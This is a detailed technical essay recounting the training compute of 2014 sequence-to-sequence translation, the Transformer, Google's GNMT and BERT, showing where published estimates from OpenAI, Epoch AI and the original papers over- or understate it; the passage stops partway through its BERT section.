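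When a paper omits the batch size or the number of steps or epochs, the best substitute is the developers' own training code, if they released it, because it usually sets these values. Code that someone else wrote later is weaker evidence because its settings may reflect newer practices.

When a paper omits training settings, framework defaults are a reasonable fallback. Hernandez and Brown retrained most of their image networks with the settings suggested with PyTorch's example models, 90 epochs with batches of 256. For the original networks, assuming 90 epochs would be right for AlexNet, 22 percent too high for VGG and 25 percent too low for ResNet. Sun and colleagues trained their own ImageNet version of ResNet for 5 million steps of 32 images, or 125 epochs, so the default would be 28 percent too low. These errors are small compared with a ninefold error in utilization. For Xception on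 ImageNet, however, 90 epochs would be only about half of the 181 inferred above.

Training plots can also help recover a missing batch size or number of epochs. Many developers cut the learning rate tenfold at fixed points, and the error often falls abruptly right after a cut. Before Hernandez and Brown replaced these sudden cuts with a gradual decline, many of their networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly 31 epochs, just after the first cut. Suppose a paper mentions a cut after 30 epochs, and the error in its plot drops at step 150,000. Then one epoch was 5,000 steps, so with 1.28 million images the batch size was 256. The end of the horizontal axis usually shows the total number of steps.

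The authors may remember the missing numbers or still have the records, though OpenAI notes that some can't disclose the details publicly. An estimate based on a private answer is hard for others to check unless the estimator publishes the number the authors gave.

If all of this fails, the estimator can calculate totals for a range of epochs, as in the Xception table, and compare them with what the hardware could have supplied. This rules out very high values more easily than low ones. Xception's K80s could have completed at most 75 epochs of JFT in 30 days, so the estimator could not have ruled out 25 epochs from the hardware alone.

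## Sequence-to-sequence translation (2014): parameters that do no arithmetic

Estimating compute from the number of parameters gives a total about five times too high for Google's 2014 sequence-to-sequence translation system, because most of its parameters aren't used in any arithmetic for a given word. The same method gives far too low a total for an image network such as AlexNet.

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) described a system that translates English into French with two LSTMs. The first reads the English sentence one word at a time, in reverse order, and stores the result as 8,000 numbers. The second starts from those numbers and produces the French sentence word by word. Each LSTM has four layers of 1,000 cells. At every French word, an output layer scores each of the 80,000 words in the French vocabulary.

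The paper reports most of the figures needed to count operations. The network has 384 million parameters, and training lasted 7.5 epochs over 12 million sentence pairs, which contain 304 million English words and 348 million French words. Training took about ten days on a machine with eight GPUs.

### Two estimates that seem to agree

OpenAI estimated the training compute by both methods. The operation count is:

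(348 + 304) × 10^6 words × (0.380 × 10^9) × 2 × 3 × 7.5 = 7.3 × 10^18 FLOP

The hardware-time estimate assumes that the GPUs were K20s, an NVIDIA model with a peak speed of about 3.5 teraFLOP/s:

8 × (10 × 86,400 s) × (3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.33 = 8.1 × 10^18 FLOP

(The exact product is 8.0 × 10^18. A utilization of one-third instead of 0.33 gives the printed result.)

The first total is wrong, even though the two differ by only 11 percent. The numbers in the operation count multiply to 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, 53 percent more than the printed result. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Someone may have mistakenly used five epochs instead of 7.5, which would give 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, close to the printed result. This is only a guess, but five does appear in the paper, as the number of epochs after which the developers began to lower the learning rate.

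A bigger problem than the multiplication is that the formula assumes every word, English or French, uses every parameter once. The assumption shows in its 0.380 billion multiply-adds per word, which is almost exactly the number of parameters.

### Which parameters each word uses

The reported 384 million parameters are split between two LSTMs, an output layer and two embedding tables. Each LSTM layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, so the formula given earlier gives 4 × 2,000 × 1,000 = 8 million weights per layer, or 32 million for each four-layer LSTM. The output layer has 1,000 × 80,000 = 80 million. The remaining 240 million are in the embedding tables, which hold 1,000 numbers for each of the 160,000 words in the English vocabulary and the 80,000 in the French one.

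| Part of the network | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds per English word (millions) | Multiply-adds per French word (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English embedding table | 160 | 0 | – |
| French embedding table | 80 | – | 0 |
| First LSTM | 32 | 32 | – |
| Second LSTM | 32 | – | 32 |
| Output layer | 80 | – | 80 |
| Total | 384 | 32 | 112 |

The embedding tables, which need no multiplication, contain 240 million parameters, 63 percent of the total. The backward pass does adjust the row for each word, but this takes only a few thousand operations, compared with tens of millions in the LSTM.

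With the numbers from the table, the training compute is:

(304 × 10^6 × 32 × 10^6 + 348 × 10^6 × 112 × 10^6) × 2 × 3 × 7.5 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP

The output layer accounts for 57 percent of this and the two LSTMs for the rest. OpenAI's formula gives 5.1 times as much, and its printed total is 3.3 times as much. OpenAI aimed to be correct "within a factor 2-3", so even the printed figure falls slightly outside that range.

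Leaving out the embedding tables, the usual correction for language models, is not enough here. That leaves 144 million parameters, and counting all of them for every word gives 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, still almost twice the correct figure. The estimate is too high because English words never pass through the second LSTM or the output layer, and French words never pass through the first LSTM. When a model uses separate parameters for input and output words, the estimator has to count the two kinds of words separately.

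*Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up paper, confirms that the developers expected a larger input vocabulary to add little computation. They used the same design with 200,000 English words but at most 80,000 French ones. They limited the French vocabulary because the output layer takes so much computation, whereas "a large source vocabulary is cheap". Going from 160,000 to 200,000 English words adds 40 million parameters. This would raise the training compute estimated by OpenAI's formula by about a tenth, although the actual arithmetic stays the same.

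Luong and colleagues also say the original system had an English vocabulary of 80,000, half the number in the original paper. The parameter count shows that the original paper's figure is right, because with 80,000 English words the network would have only 304 million parameters. The operation count is the same for either vocabulary size.

The remaining uncertainties in the count are small:

- The network also processes a marker at the end of each sentence. If the reported word counts leave it out, adding one English and one French word per sentence pair raises the total by 3.5 percent.
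- The first layer needs no correction of the kind that lowered AlexNet's total by 5 percent. Training adjusts the embeddings, so the backward pass has to continue through the first layer to reach them.
- Sentences in a batch differ in length, and the computer wastes work on the empty positions after the short ones. Sutskever and colleagues put sentences of similar length together, which doubled the training speed. Random batches therefore wasted about half the computation. Some waste probably remained after the change, but the count includes only real words.

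### Checking the count against the reported speed

Sutskever and colleagues report that the eight GPUs processed 6,300 words per second, counting both languages. At that speed, the whole run would take:

652 × 10^6 × 7.5 / 6,300 ≈ 776,000 s, or 9.0 days

This fits the reported "about ten days" and confirms the number of words processed. If the speed had meant 6,300 words of each language per second, the run would have taken less than five days. The ten-day figure is also evidence against five epochs, which would have taken only six days.

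The training time can't show how many operations each word takes, but the speed of a single GPU helps with that. Before dividing the work among eight GPUs, the developers ran the same network on one, at about 1,700 words per second. BINUS University's *NVIDIA Tesla K20* gives the K20's peak speed as 3.52 teraFLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If the GPUs were K20s, the three versions of the operation count imply these utilizations:

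| Version of the count | FLOP per word, averaged over both languages | Utilization on one GPU | Utilization on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's formula | 2.28 × 10^9 | 110% | 51% |
| OpenAI's printed total | 1.49 × 10^9 | 72% | 33% |
| Recount | 0.45 × 10^9 | 22% | 10% |

OpenAI's formula would require a K20 to run faster than its peak speed, which is impossible. The printed total would require 72 percent of peak, which is very high for 2014. But on eight GPUs, all three versions look possible, and the printed total implies exactly the 33 percent that OpenAI usually assumed. A comparison based only on the full run would therefore have favored the printed total, which is wrong.

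The recount's 10 percent utilization comes from the reported speed. Dividing 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP by the maximum eight K20s could have performed in ten full days gives 9 percent. The difference amounts to about one day, which could be rounding or time when the machine was doing something other than training.

OpenAI assumed the GPU was a K20. Neither Sutskever and colleagues nor Luong and colleagues name the GPU when describing the hardware. The K20 is a reasonable guess because Krizhevsky used one at Google in the same year. Sutskever also worked at OpenAI when it published the estimate, so he may have supplied the detail. But NVIDIA also sold the K10, K20X and K40 in the same product line, and a K10 card contains two GPUs. If the GPUs were K40s, at OpenAI's figure of 4.2 teraFLOP/s, utilization over ten days would be about 8 percent. If they were GTX 580s, the older GPU used for AlexNet, it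 would be 20 percent. All of these utilizations are below the standard assumption of 33 percent, so that assumption gives too high a total in every case.

### Why the GPUs were idle so much of the time

Part of the loss would have occurred even if the developers had not divided the work, since a single K20 would have reached only 22 percent of its peak. The main reason is probably that an LSTM has to finish one word before it can start the next, so the GPU performs a long series of fairly small matrix multiplications. The paper has no measurements that would confirm this.

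Using eight GPUs instead of one cut utilization by more than half. Speed rose from 1,700 to 6,300 words per second, a factor of 3.7, whereas perfect division of the work would have given a factor of eight. The developers put each of the four LSTM layers on its own GPU and split the output layer among the other four. Each layer passed its result to the next GPU as soon as it finished a word.

This arrangement leaves GPUs idle even if everything else works perfectly. While the network reads the English sentence, the four output-layer GPUs have nothing to do. Once it starts producing French, each of them has to do 20 million multiply-adds per word, compared with 8 million on each LSTM GPU, so the LSTM GPUs spend much of their time waiting. If the only limit is the busiest GPU in each stage, the share of the machine's capacity in use can be at most:

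(304 × 32 + 348 × 112) / (8 × (304 × 8 + 348 × 20)) ≈ 65%

That would make eight GPUs at most 5.2 times as fast as one. The actual speedup was lower, presumably because sending results between GPUs takes time and each layer has to wait for the one below it at the start of a sentence.

Sutskever later described the arrangement as a mistake. In a 2024 talk about the translation paper, reproduced in the blog post *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, he recalls a 3.5-fold speedup from eight GPUs and says that "pipelining is not wise". Pipelining gives each GPU its own layer and passes results along.

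An estimator could have anticipated some of this from the two speeds reported in the hardware section, which show that the eight GPUs together ran at less than half of eight times the speed of one. Even if a single GPU had reached 33 percent utilization, the eight would have averaged 15 percent, and the hardware-time estimate would have been 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 8.1 × 10^18.

### One network or five

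The totals so far are for training one network, but the paper's best-known result came from an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks. Sutskever and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the batches.

They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches one made by a person. An older system that did not rely on a neural network for the translation itself scored 33.30 on the same test. One of their networks fell short of that, and only the larger ensemble clearly beat it:

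| Networks | BLEU score | Training compute, recounted (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.59 | 2.2 × 10^18 |
| 2 | 33.27 | 4.4 × 10^18 |
| 5 | 34.81 | 1.1 × 10^19 |

For all three scores, the system kept the 12 most promising partial translations at each step. Keeping only two lowered the five-network score slightly, to 34.50. According to the paper, translating with five networks and two partial translations takes less compute than translating with one network and 12, but training five networks takes five times as much compute as training one.

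A single training run took 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP. For a comparison with a later system that matched the score of 34.81, the right total is 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP for all five networks, because no single network in the paper reached that score. The paper also reports a score of 36.5, but there the five networks only helped choose among 1,000 candidate translations per sentence from the older system. A complete total for 36.5 would also have to include the compute used to build that system.

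Some published totals include all five networks without making this obvious. Hernandez and Brown use 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP in their 61-fold comparison with the Transformer. They attribute this estimate for the translation system to OpenAI's 2018 analysis, but it does not appear there. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list that accompanied their study, labels the entry as an ensemble and gives 465 teraflop/s-days, five times the hardware-time estimate of 93 for one network. Epoch AI lists 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, five times the correct product of OpenAI's formula, so its entry probably also covers five networks, at about 384 million multiply-adds per word.

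| Method | One network (FLOP) | Five networks (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's printed operation count | 7.3 × 10^18 | 3.7 × 10^19 |
| OpenAI's formula, multiplied correctly | 1.1 × 10^19 | 5.6 × 10^19 |
| Hardware time at 33 percent utilization | 8.1 × 10^18 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| Recount | 2.2 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^19 |

The lowest and highest figures for this paper differ by a factor of about 25. By coincidence, the recount for five networks is almost the same as the result of OpenAI's formula for one, so a total of 1.1 × 10^19 could be either a correct figure for the ensemble or an inflated one for a single network.

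Multiplying by the number of networks works here because all five had the same design. The ensembles of Luong and colleagues mixed networks of different sizes. One combined five networks with four layers per LSTM and three with six layers, all with a French vocabulary of 40,000. Over eight epochs of the same 12 million sentence pairs, a four-layer network takes about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP and a six-layer network about 2.2 × 10^18, for a total of 1.5 × 10^19 for all eight networks.

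## Google's translation system and the Transformer (2016–2017): totals taken from chip time

The paper that introduced the Transformer was unusual for 2017 in giving training compute in FLOP, both for its own models and for competing translation systems. The figures are estimates from hardware time, though they look like operation counts, and the one for the large Transformer is more than twice the compute required to train it. Hernandez and Brown used three of these figures to calculate their 61-fold and 9-fold efficiency gains in translation.

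### The speeds behind the cost table

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, multiplied the training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimate of the speed each GPU could sustain in 32-bit arithmetic. They trained the large Transformer for 3.5 days on eight P100s:

8 × (3.5 × 86,400 s) × (9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s) ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

A sustained speed should already allow for the time a chip spends waiting, so the formula has no separate utilization. But the speeds in the paper are close to the chips' peaks:

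| GPU | Assumed sustained speed (teraFLOP/s) | Peak at the standard clock speed | Peak at the highest clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| K40 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| M40 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| P100 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10.6 |

The 9.3 teraFLOP/s mentioned earlier for the P100 is for a slower version of the card. The paper also uses 2.8 teraFLOP/s for the K80, a figure that needs a longer explanation because a K80 contains two chips.

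The K40 figure can be checked against measurements in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017). The paper describes a translation system with mixture-of-experts layers, which was trained for six days on 64 K40s to translate English into French. The cost table lists this system at 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 64 × 6 × 86,400 × 3.7 × 10^12. The paper also reports how fast the K40s ran while training language models, mostly between 0.7 and 1.6 teraFLOP/s, counting a multiply-add as two operations and including the backward pass. If the translation system ran at similar speeds, its entry is between two and five times too high. Noam Shazeer co-wrote both papers, so the measurements were presumably available when the cost table was made.

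### Counting the large Transformer

The Transformer has two halves. The encoder processes the sentence to be translated, and the decoder produces the translation. Each half has six layers. An encoder layer has the 12d² weights described earlier, where d is the width. A decoder layer has another 4d² for a second attention step, which looks at the encoder's output, so it has 16d². The large model has a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. A single matrix serves as the embedding table for both languages and as the output layer. The number of weights is:

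6 × (12 + 16) × 1,024² + 37,000 × 1,024 ≈ 214 million

Vaswani and colleagues report 213 million.

As in the 2014 translation system, no token uses all of these weights. A source token passes through the encoder, and the decoder's second attention step then calculates a key and a value from the encoder's output. A target token uses the rest of the decoder and the output layer. Together, one source token and one target token use every weight once. Because the embeddings and the output layer share a matrix, there are no separate embedding tables to subtract.

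Each training step processed about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens, and training lasted 300,000 steps:

6 × (214 × 10^6) × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP

This is 42 percent of the paper's figure. Since the paper assumed peak speed, the implied utilization is also 42 percent, or about 4.0 teraFLOP/s per GPU. That is believable for the first version of the code, because Patterson and colleagues later measured 6.7 teraFLOP/s for a Transformer on the same type of chip.

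The count leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which add less than 1 percent because the sentences are short. According to *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network* (2018), the English–German training data contain 4.5 million sentence pairs with 116 million English and 110 million German words, or about 25 words per sentence. For English–French, the vocabulary was 32,000 instead of 37,000, which lowers the total by 2 percent. The training compute table gives the same figure for both language pairs, which is reasonable because the number of steps was the same.

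The batch size is easy to misread. Applying the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token to all 50,000 tokens in a batch gives 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, which is twice the correct count but close enough to the published 2.3 × 10^19 to look like a confirmation. That total would require the GPUs to run at 83 percent of their peak, which is suspiciously high. The batch size cannot be per GPU, because the eight GPUs would then have had to run at more than three times their peak speed.

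The smaller version of the model, called the base model, has a width of 512 and trained for 100,000 steps. By the same formula it has 63 million weights, slightly fewer than the 65 million reported:

6 × (63 × 10^6) × 25,000 × 100,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10^17 FLOP

The paper gives 3.3 × 10^18 for the base model, from 12 hours on the same eight GPUs, so the implied utilization is 29 percent. Rounding explains part of the gap with the large model. At the reported 0.4 seconds per step, 100,000 steps take 11.1 hours, which raises the utilization to 31 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the base model's smaller matrices, which keep a GPU less busy. As a result, the cost table overstates the base model's compute by a factor of 3.5 and the large model's by 2.4. The large model took ten times as much compute as the base model, compared with seven times in the table.

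### Two other totals for the large model

| Source | Method | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | Chip time at peak speed | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| OpenAI | Probably chip time at one-third utilization | 7.7 × 10^18 |
| Epoch AI | Operation count | 7.0 × 10^18 |
| Recount | Operation count | 9.6 × 10^18 |

OpenAI lists the Transformer at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, among notable results that needed only modest compute. It doesn't show the calculation, but 0.089 petaflop/s-days is 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP, a third of the paper's figure. OpenAI therefore seems to have recognized that 9.5 teraFLOP/s is a peak speed and applied its usual utilization rate, which gives a total 20 percent below the count. Two years later, Hernandez and Brown used the paper's uncorrected figure of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

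Epoch AI uses the large Transformer as a worked example in its tutorial and repeats the example in its database documentation. The example's total of 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP is 28 percent too low, mainly because of one wrong number for the attention layers.

The large Transformer divides each attention layer into 16 heads, which are smaller attention calculations that run side by side. Each head works with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. To calculate them, however, it uses all 1,024 numbers that represent the token. The example gives each head only 64 inputs. For one attention layer and an average sentence of 20 tokens, its formula is:

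2 × 16 × (64 × 192 + 20 × 128 + 64 × 1,024) ≈ 2.6 million FLOP per token

The first 64 in the parentheses should be 1,024, which gives 8.5 million. This correction raises the forward pass from 3.1 × 10^8 to 4.2 × 10^8 FLOP and the training total to 9.3 × 10^18. Also changing the example's assumed vocabulary from 30,000 to 37,000 brings the total to 9.7 × 10^18, which agrees with the recount once the comparisons between tokens are included.

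The error is hard to notice because the same example arrives at 2.1 × 10^8 parameters, and Epoch AI points out that this matches the reported 213 million. The match is a coincidence:

| Part of the network | Parameters in Epoch AI's example (millions) | Parameters in the paper's design (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 22.4 | 75.5 |
| Fully connected blocks | 100.7 | 100.7 |
| Embeddings and output layer | 92.2 | 37.9 |
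| Total | 215 | 214 |

The example leaves out 53 million attention weights. It also counts 54 million weights that don't exist, because it treats the two embedding tables and the output layer as three separate matrices when the model uses one shared matrix for all three. Counting that matrix once would have given a total of 154 million, and the missing attention weights would have been obvious.

Vaswani and colleagues also report enough variants of the base model to settle the question without relying on a single total. The model has 36 million parameters with two layers in each half and 80 million with eight, so each additional pair of layers adds 7.3 million. The formula 28d² gives 7.3 million for a width of 512, while the method in Epoch AI's example would give 5.3 million. Subtracting two pairs of layers from the 36-million-parameter variant leaves about 21 million parameters for the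 vocabulary, which is close to the 19 million in one 37,000 × 512 matrix and far below the 57 million needed for three.

A two-digit match that allows several choices about what to include is much weaker evidence than the exact match for AlexNet. Checking the parameter count also cannot reveal errors in arithmetic that involves no parameters, such as the comparisons between tokens.

### Google's 2016 system: a 49-fold disagreement

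In 2016, Google began replacing its older translation software with a neural network called GNMT (Google Neural Machine Translation). In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) described it as similar to the 2014 system but much deeper, with eight LSTM layers to read a sentence and eight to write the translation. They trained versions on a public English–French benchmark of 36 million sentence pairs and on Google's own much larger datasets.

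The Transformer paper puts GNMT's training compute for English–French at 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. OpenAI has 6.9 × 10^21:

96 × (9 × 86,400 s) × (8.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.33 × √(10 × 100) ≈ 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP

The printed total is 4 percent higher than the product of the printed factors. Using the K80's full advertised speed of 8.74 teraFLOP/s would explain most of the difference. Both estimates start from 96 K80s, and the gap between them breaks down as follows:

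| Choice | Transformer paper | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of training | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Speed per K80 (teraFLOP/s) | 2.8 | 8.5 × 0.33 = 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Allowance for production data | None | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Unexplained difference in OpenAI's product | – | – | 1.04 |
| Total (FLOP) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 6.9 × 10^21 | 49 |

The difference in days comes from a second stage of training. Wu and colleagues trained the basic English–French model for about six days, then spent about three more on reinforcement learning, which taught the network to favor those of its own translations that scored well. This raised the average BLEU score from 38.95 to 39.92. The Transformer paper pairs the higher score with only six days of training, probably because Shazeer and colleagues had listed both versions at six days. Reaching that score took about nine days, which at the same assumed speed gives 2.1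 × 10^20 FLOP.

Six days would have been the better figure for the production model. Wu and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on Google's own data, because human judges had seen no benefit from it. OpenAI's formula includes that stage in the benchmark model's training time, which it then scales up for the production data.

### The guess about production data

The factor √(10 × 100) ≈ 31.6 accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. OpenAI explains that the production model used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times. It therefore processed 10 to 100 times as many training examples, and OpenAI took the geometric mean of those two values.

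The first part of this reasoning comes from Wu and colleagues, who describe Google's collections as two to three orders of magnitude larger than the public ones. They don't mention a single pass through the data and write only that they trained the production models "for more steps". OpenAI may have learned more from the developers, but it presents the factor as an adjustment and cites no measured training time.

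With the factor included, training would have taken 96 K80s about 285 days. But Shazeer and colleagues list six days on 96 K80s for the GNMT model trained on Google's production English–French data, the same as for the benchmark. This doesn't look like a copying error, because they also write that their own model did better after one-sixth of the time, and they had trained it for one day. Even if all 96 were complete cards running at their highest peak speed, they could have performed only 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP in six days, one-sixteenth of OpenAI's total.

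*Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), a second Google paper, also points to a much shorter run than 285 days. It compares twelve production models, one per language pair, with a single model trained on all twelve pairs, and gives the total training time for all the models as "in the order of weeks". Google could have used more GPUs for some of the models, so this alone doesn't rule out a larger total.

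### One K80 or two

Both estimates use 2.8 teraFLOP/s per K80, but they seem to mean different things by it. According to NVIDIA's *Tesla K80 GPU Accelerator*, the card holds two separate GPU chips with 2,496 cores each. The cores normally run at 560 MHz and can speed up to 875 MHz if the power and temperature limits allow it. With two operations per core per cycle, there are four possible peak speeds:

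| | Peak at 560 MHz (teraFLOP/s) | Peak at 875 MHz (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Whole card | 5.6 | 8.7 |

Readers can get either figure for the card from NVIDIA's own material. The company advertised up to 8.74 teraFLOP/s, but one of its datasheets lists 5.6.

OpenAI clearly meant a whole card at one-third utilization. The Transformer paper doesn't explain its 2.8, which could be either that or the peak speed of one chip at its normal clock rate. The single-chip reading fits better because the paper's speeds for the other three GPUs are also near their peaks. If 2.8 meant a third of a card, the paper would be allowing for idle time on a competitor's GPUs but not on Google's own.

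The training setup suggests that Google's "96 K80 GPUs" were 96 chips, or 48 cards. Wu and colleagues ran 12 copies of the network at once and spread each copy over eight GPUs, usually in one machine, for a total of 96. Software treats the two chips on a K80 card as separate GPUs, so 96 cards would have provided 192.

A remark about translation speed points the same way. Wu and colleagues mention that the two processors in a host machine had more than two-thirds of the peak speed of its K80 GPU. The processors had 44 physical cores between them, and cores of that generation could perform 32 FLOP per cycle. To reach two-thirds of a whole card's 8.7 teraFLOP/s, they would have needed to run at about 4.1 GHz, which is far too fast for server processors with that many cores. For one chip's 4.4 teraFLOP/s, about 2.1 GHz would have been enough. (This clue is weaker if the comparison was with a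 card at its normal clock speed, which would require 2.7 GHz.)

If Google used 96 chips, OpenAI's formula counts twice as much hardware as there was. The Transformer paper's formula counts the hardware correctly but assumes that it ran at its normal peak speed for all six days.

### An operation count for GNMT

Neither estimate counts operations, although Google published enough to do so approximately. Shazeer and colleagues give GNMT 278 million parameters and 214 million multiply-adds per "timestep". The difference of 64 million is about the size of two embedding tables with 32,000 rows of 1,024 numbers. The layers in Wu and colleagues' description confirm what a timestep includes:

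| Part of the network | Multiply-adds (millions) |
|---|---|
| Bottom encoder layer, which reads in both directions | 16.8 |
| Second encoder layer, with 2,048 inputs | 12.6 |
| Six more encoder layers | 50.3 |
| Eight decoder layers, each with 2,048 inputs | 100.7 |
| Attention | 2.1 |
| Output layer | 32.8 |
| Total | 215 |

The 214 million therefore covers one source token and one target token together, as in the Transformer.

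The number of sentence pairs comes from the training schedule. For English–French, Wu and colleagues began lowering the learning rate after 1.2 million steps and continued for another 800,000. With 128 pairs per step, that makes 256 million pairs, or 7.1 passes through the data. The sentences in the part of this benchmark used for the 2014 system averaged 25 English and 29 French words. GNMT split some words into smaller pieces. The example sentence in the paper has 11 words and becomes 13 tokens, so 30 tokens per sentence is a reasonable round figure. The basic model's training compute is then:

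(256 × 10^6) × 30 × (214 × 10^6) × 2 × 3 ≈ 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP

This is about one-fourteenth of the figure in the Transformer paper, and nearly the same as the count for the large Transformer. On 96 chips at their normal clock speed, it implies 7 percent utilization. That is low, but the 2014 system, which split its layers among GPUs in a similar way, reached only about 10 percent. GNMT's 12 copies also updated the shared weights asynchronously, as in the JFT runs, where utilization was similarly low.

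The main uncertainty is what counts as a step. If each of the 12 copies completed 2 million steps, the total would be 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, close to the Transformer paper's figure. But the network would then have gone through the data 85 times, whereas OpenAI's note assumes about ten passes for the benchmark. The chips would also have had to run at 54 to 85 percent of their peak, depending on the clock speed, which is hard to believe for a network of this kind in 2016.

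The count excludes reinforcement learning, which lasted 400,000 steps. During that stage the network sampled 15 translations of each sentence, so each step took much more arithmetic than before. The paper doesn't explain how much of the work the samples shared, so a separate count would be too speculative to be useful.

The best evidence for the production model comes from the multilingual version. Shazeer and colleagues report that it processed about 3 billion sentence pairs in 21 days on 96 GPUs, with 212 million multiply-adds per timestep. If the sentences were as long as those in the benchmark, training took 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* says the developers trained the multilingual model only a little longer than the models for single language pairs, so a typical production model may have used nearly as much compute. That estimate doesn't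 fit well with the six days listed for English–French. At the multilingual model's rate of about 1,650 pairs per second, a model would have processed 860 million pairs in six days, using 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Assumption about the production model | Sentence pairs processed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Six days at the multilingual model's rate | 0.86 billion | 3.3 × 10^19 |
| As many pairs as the multilingual model | 3 billion | 1.1 × 10^20 |
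| One pass through 316 times the benchmark data | 11.4 billion | 4.4 × 10^20 |
| OpenAI's formula | – | 6.9 × 10^21 |

The third row uses OpenAI's guess about the data but replaces the chip-time figure with a count. OpenAI's total is still 16 times higher than the result. The guess explains why the two published figures differ, but both also assume a speed that the chips probably never came close to. The production model's total is more likely between 3 × 10^19 and 1.1 × 10^20, unless Google trained it on far more hardware than it described.

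## BERT (2018): one model, several published totals

Two published counts of the operations used to train BERT-Large, a language model from Google, differ by a factor of 2.8, though both cover the same training run. The BERT paper also describes the training schedule in two inconsistent ways. On the more literal reading, the run used less than half as many operations as the lower count.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model built from the encoder half of the Transformer. During pre-training, the model predicts 15 percent of the tokens in a text, most of which are hidden, and whether two passages followed each other in the original document. Developers can then adapt it to a task such as answering questions. For the results in the paper, this second stage took at most an hour on one Cloud TPU (four chips). That would add at most about 2 percent to the total, so the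 estimates here cover only pre-training.

BERT-Large has 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and about 340 million parameters. Pre-training took a million steps with batches of 256 sequences. The sequences had 128 tokens for the first 90 percent of the steps and 512 for the rest. The run lasted four days on 16 Cloud TPUs (64 chips).

### Counting with two sequence lengths

If every sequence had 512 tokens, the number of tokens would be:

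256 × 512 × 10^6 ≈ 131 billion

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token then gives 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. With the two sequence lengths, the number of tokens is much smaller:

256 × (900,000 × 128 + 100,000 × 512) ≈ 42.6 billion

The same rule now gives 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP, about a third as much.

A layer-by-layer count changes these results only slightly. In the forward pass, the weights in the 24 layers take 604 million FLOP per token. The comparisons between tokens add 13 million when the sequence has 128 tokens and 50 million when it has 512. These figures shouldn't be halved, because BERT compares each token with the whole sequence. The output layer takes about 61 million FLOP for each token it processes, but BERT uses it only for the 15 percent of tokens it predicts, so the average across all tokens is 9 million.

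The short sequences contain 29.5 billion tokens and the long ones 13.1 billion, so the training compute is:

3 × (626 × 10^6 × 29.5 × 10^9 + 664 × 10^6 × 13.1 × 10^9) ≈ 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP

The detailed count is 6 percent below the simple rule's result. BERT uses one matrix as both its embedding table and its output layer, and the rule counts that matrix in full for every token. This overcount is larger than the compute the rule omits by ignoring comparisons between tokens. If every sequence has 512 tokens, the detailed count is 2.6 × 10^20.

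Some sequences were shorter than the limit, so a count of real tokens only would be somewhat lower.

### Forty epochs or thirteen

The paper's own description of the run doesn't match 42.6 billion tokens. Devlin and colleagues give the batch size as 256 sequences of 512 tokens, which they round to 128,000 tokens, and say that a million steps amount to about 40 epochs of a 3.3-billion-word dataset. The epoch count is correct only if every batch had about 128,000 tokens. With 256 sequences per batch at the two reported lengths, the run would have covered the data about 13 times, or fewer if many words were split into several tokens.

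One explanation is that the developers ignored the short sequences when they calculated the number of epochs. Another is that they used 1,024 sequences per batch while the sequences were short, which would have kept the number of tokens constant. In that case, the total is:

3 × (0.9 × 626 + 0.1 × 664) × 10^6 × 131 × 10^9 ≈ 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP

The paper has evidence both for a constant 256 sequences per batch and for a constant 128,000 tokens per batch. It gives no batch size other than 256 sequences, and it describes the short sequences as a way to speed up training. They would have cut the arithmetic by 69 percent if the number of sequences stayed constant, but by only 5 percent if the number of tokens did. A 5 percent cut seems hardly worth the trouble, although the saving in time could have been larger, because comparisons between tokens can take up a larger share of the running time than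 of the operations. On the other hand, the figure of 128,000 tokens per batch appears several times in the paper, including in a comparison with another model.

The total is 8.1 × 10^19 if the schedule is taken as written, but 2.5 × 10^20 remains possible. This uncertainty is far larger than any from the comparisons or the output layer.

### Where the published totals come from

The lower published total, 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, comes from *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a way to pre-train models like BERT with less compute and included compute figures for comparison. It counts a multiply-add as two operations, but makes two other assumptions that differ from the usual method.

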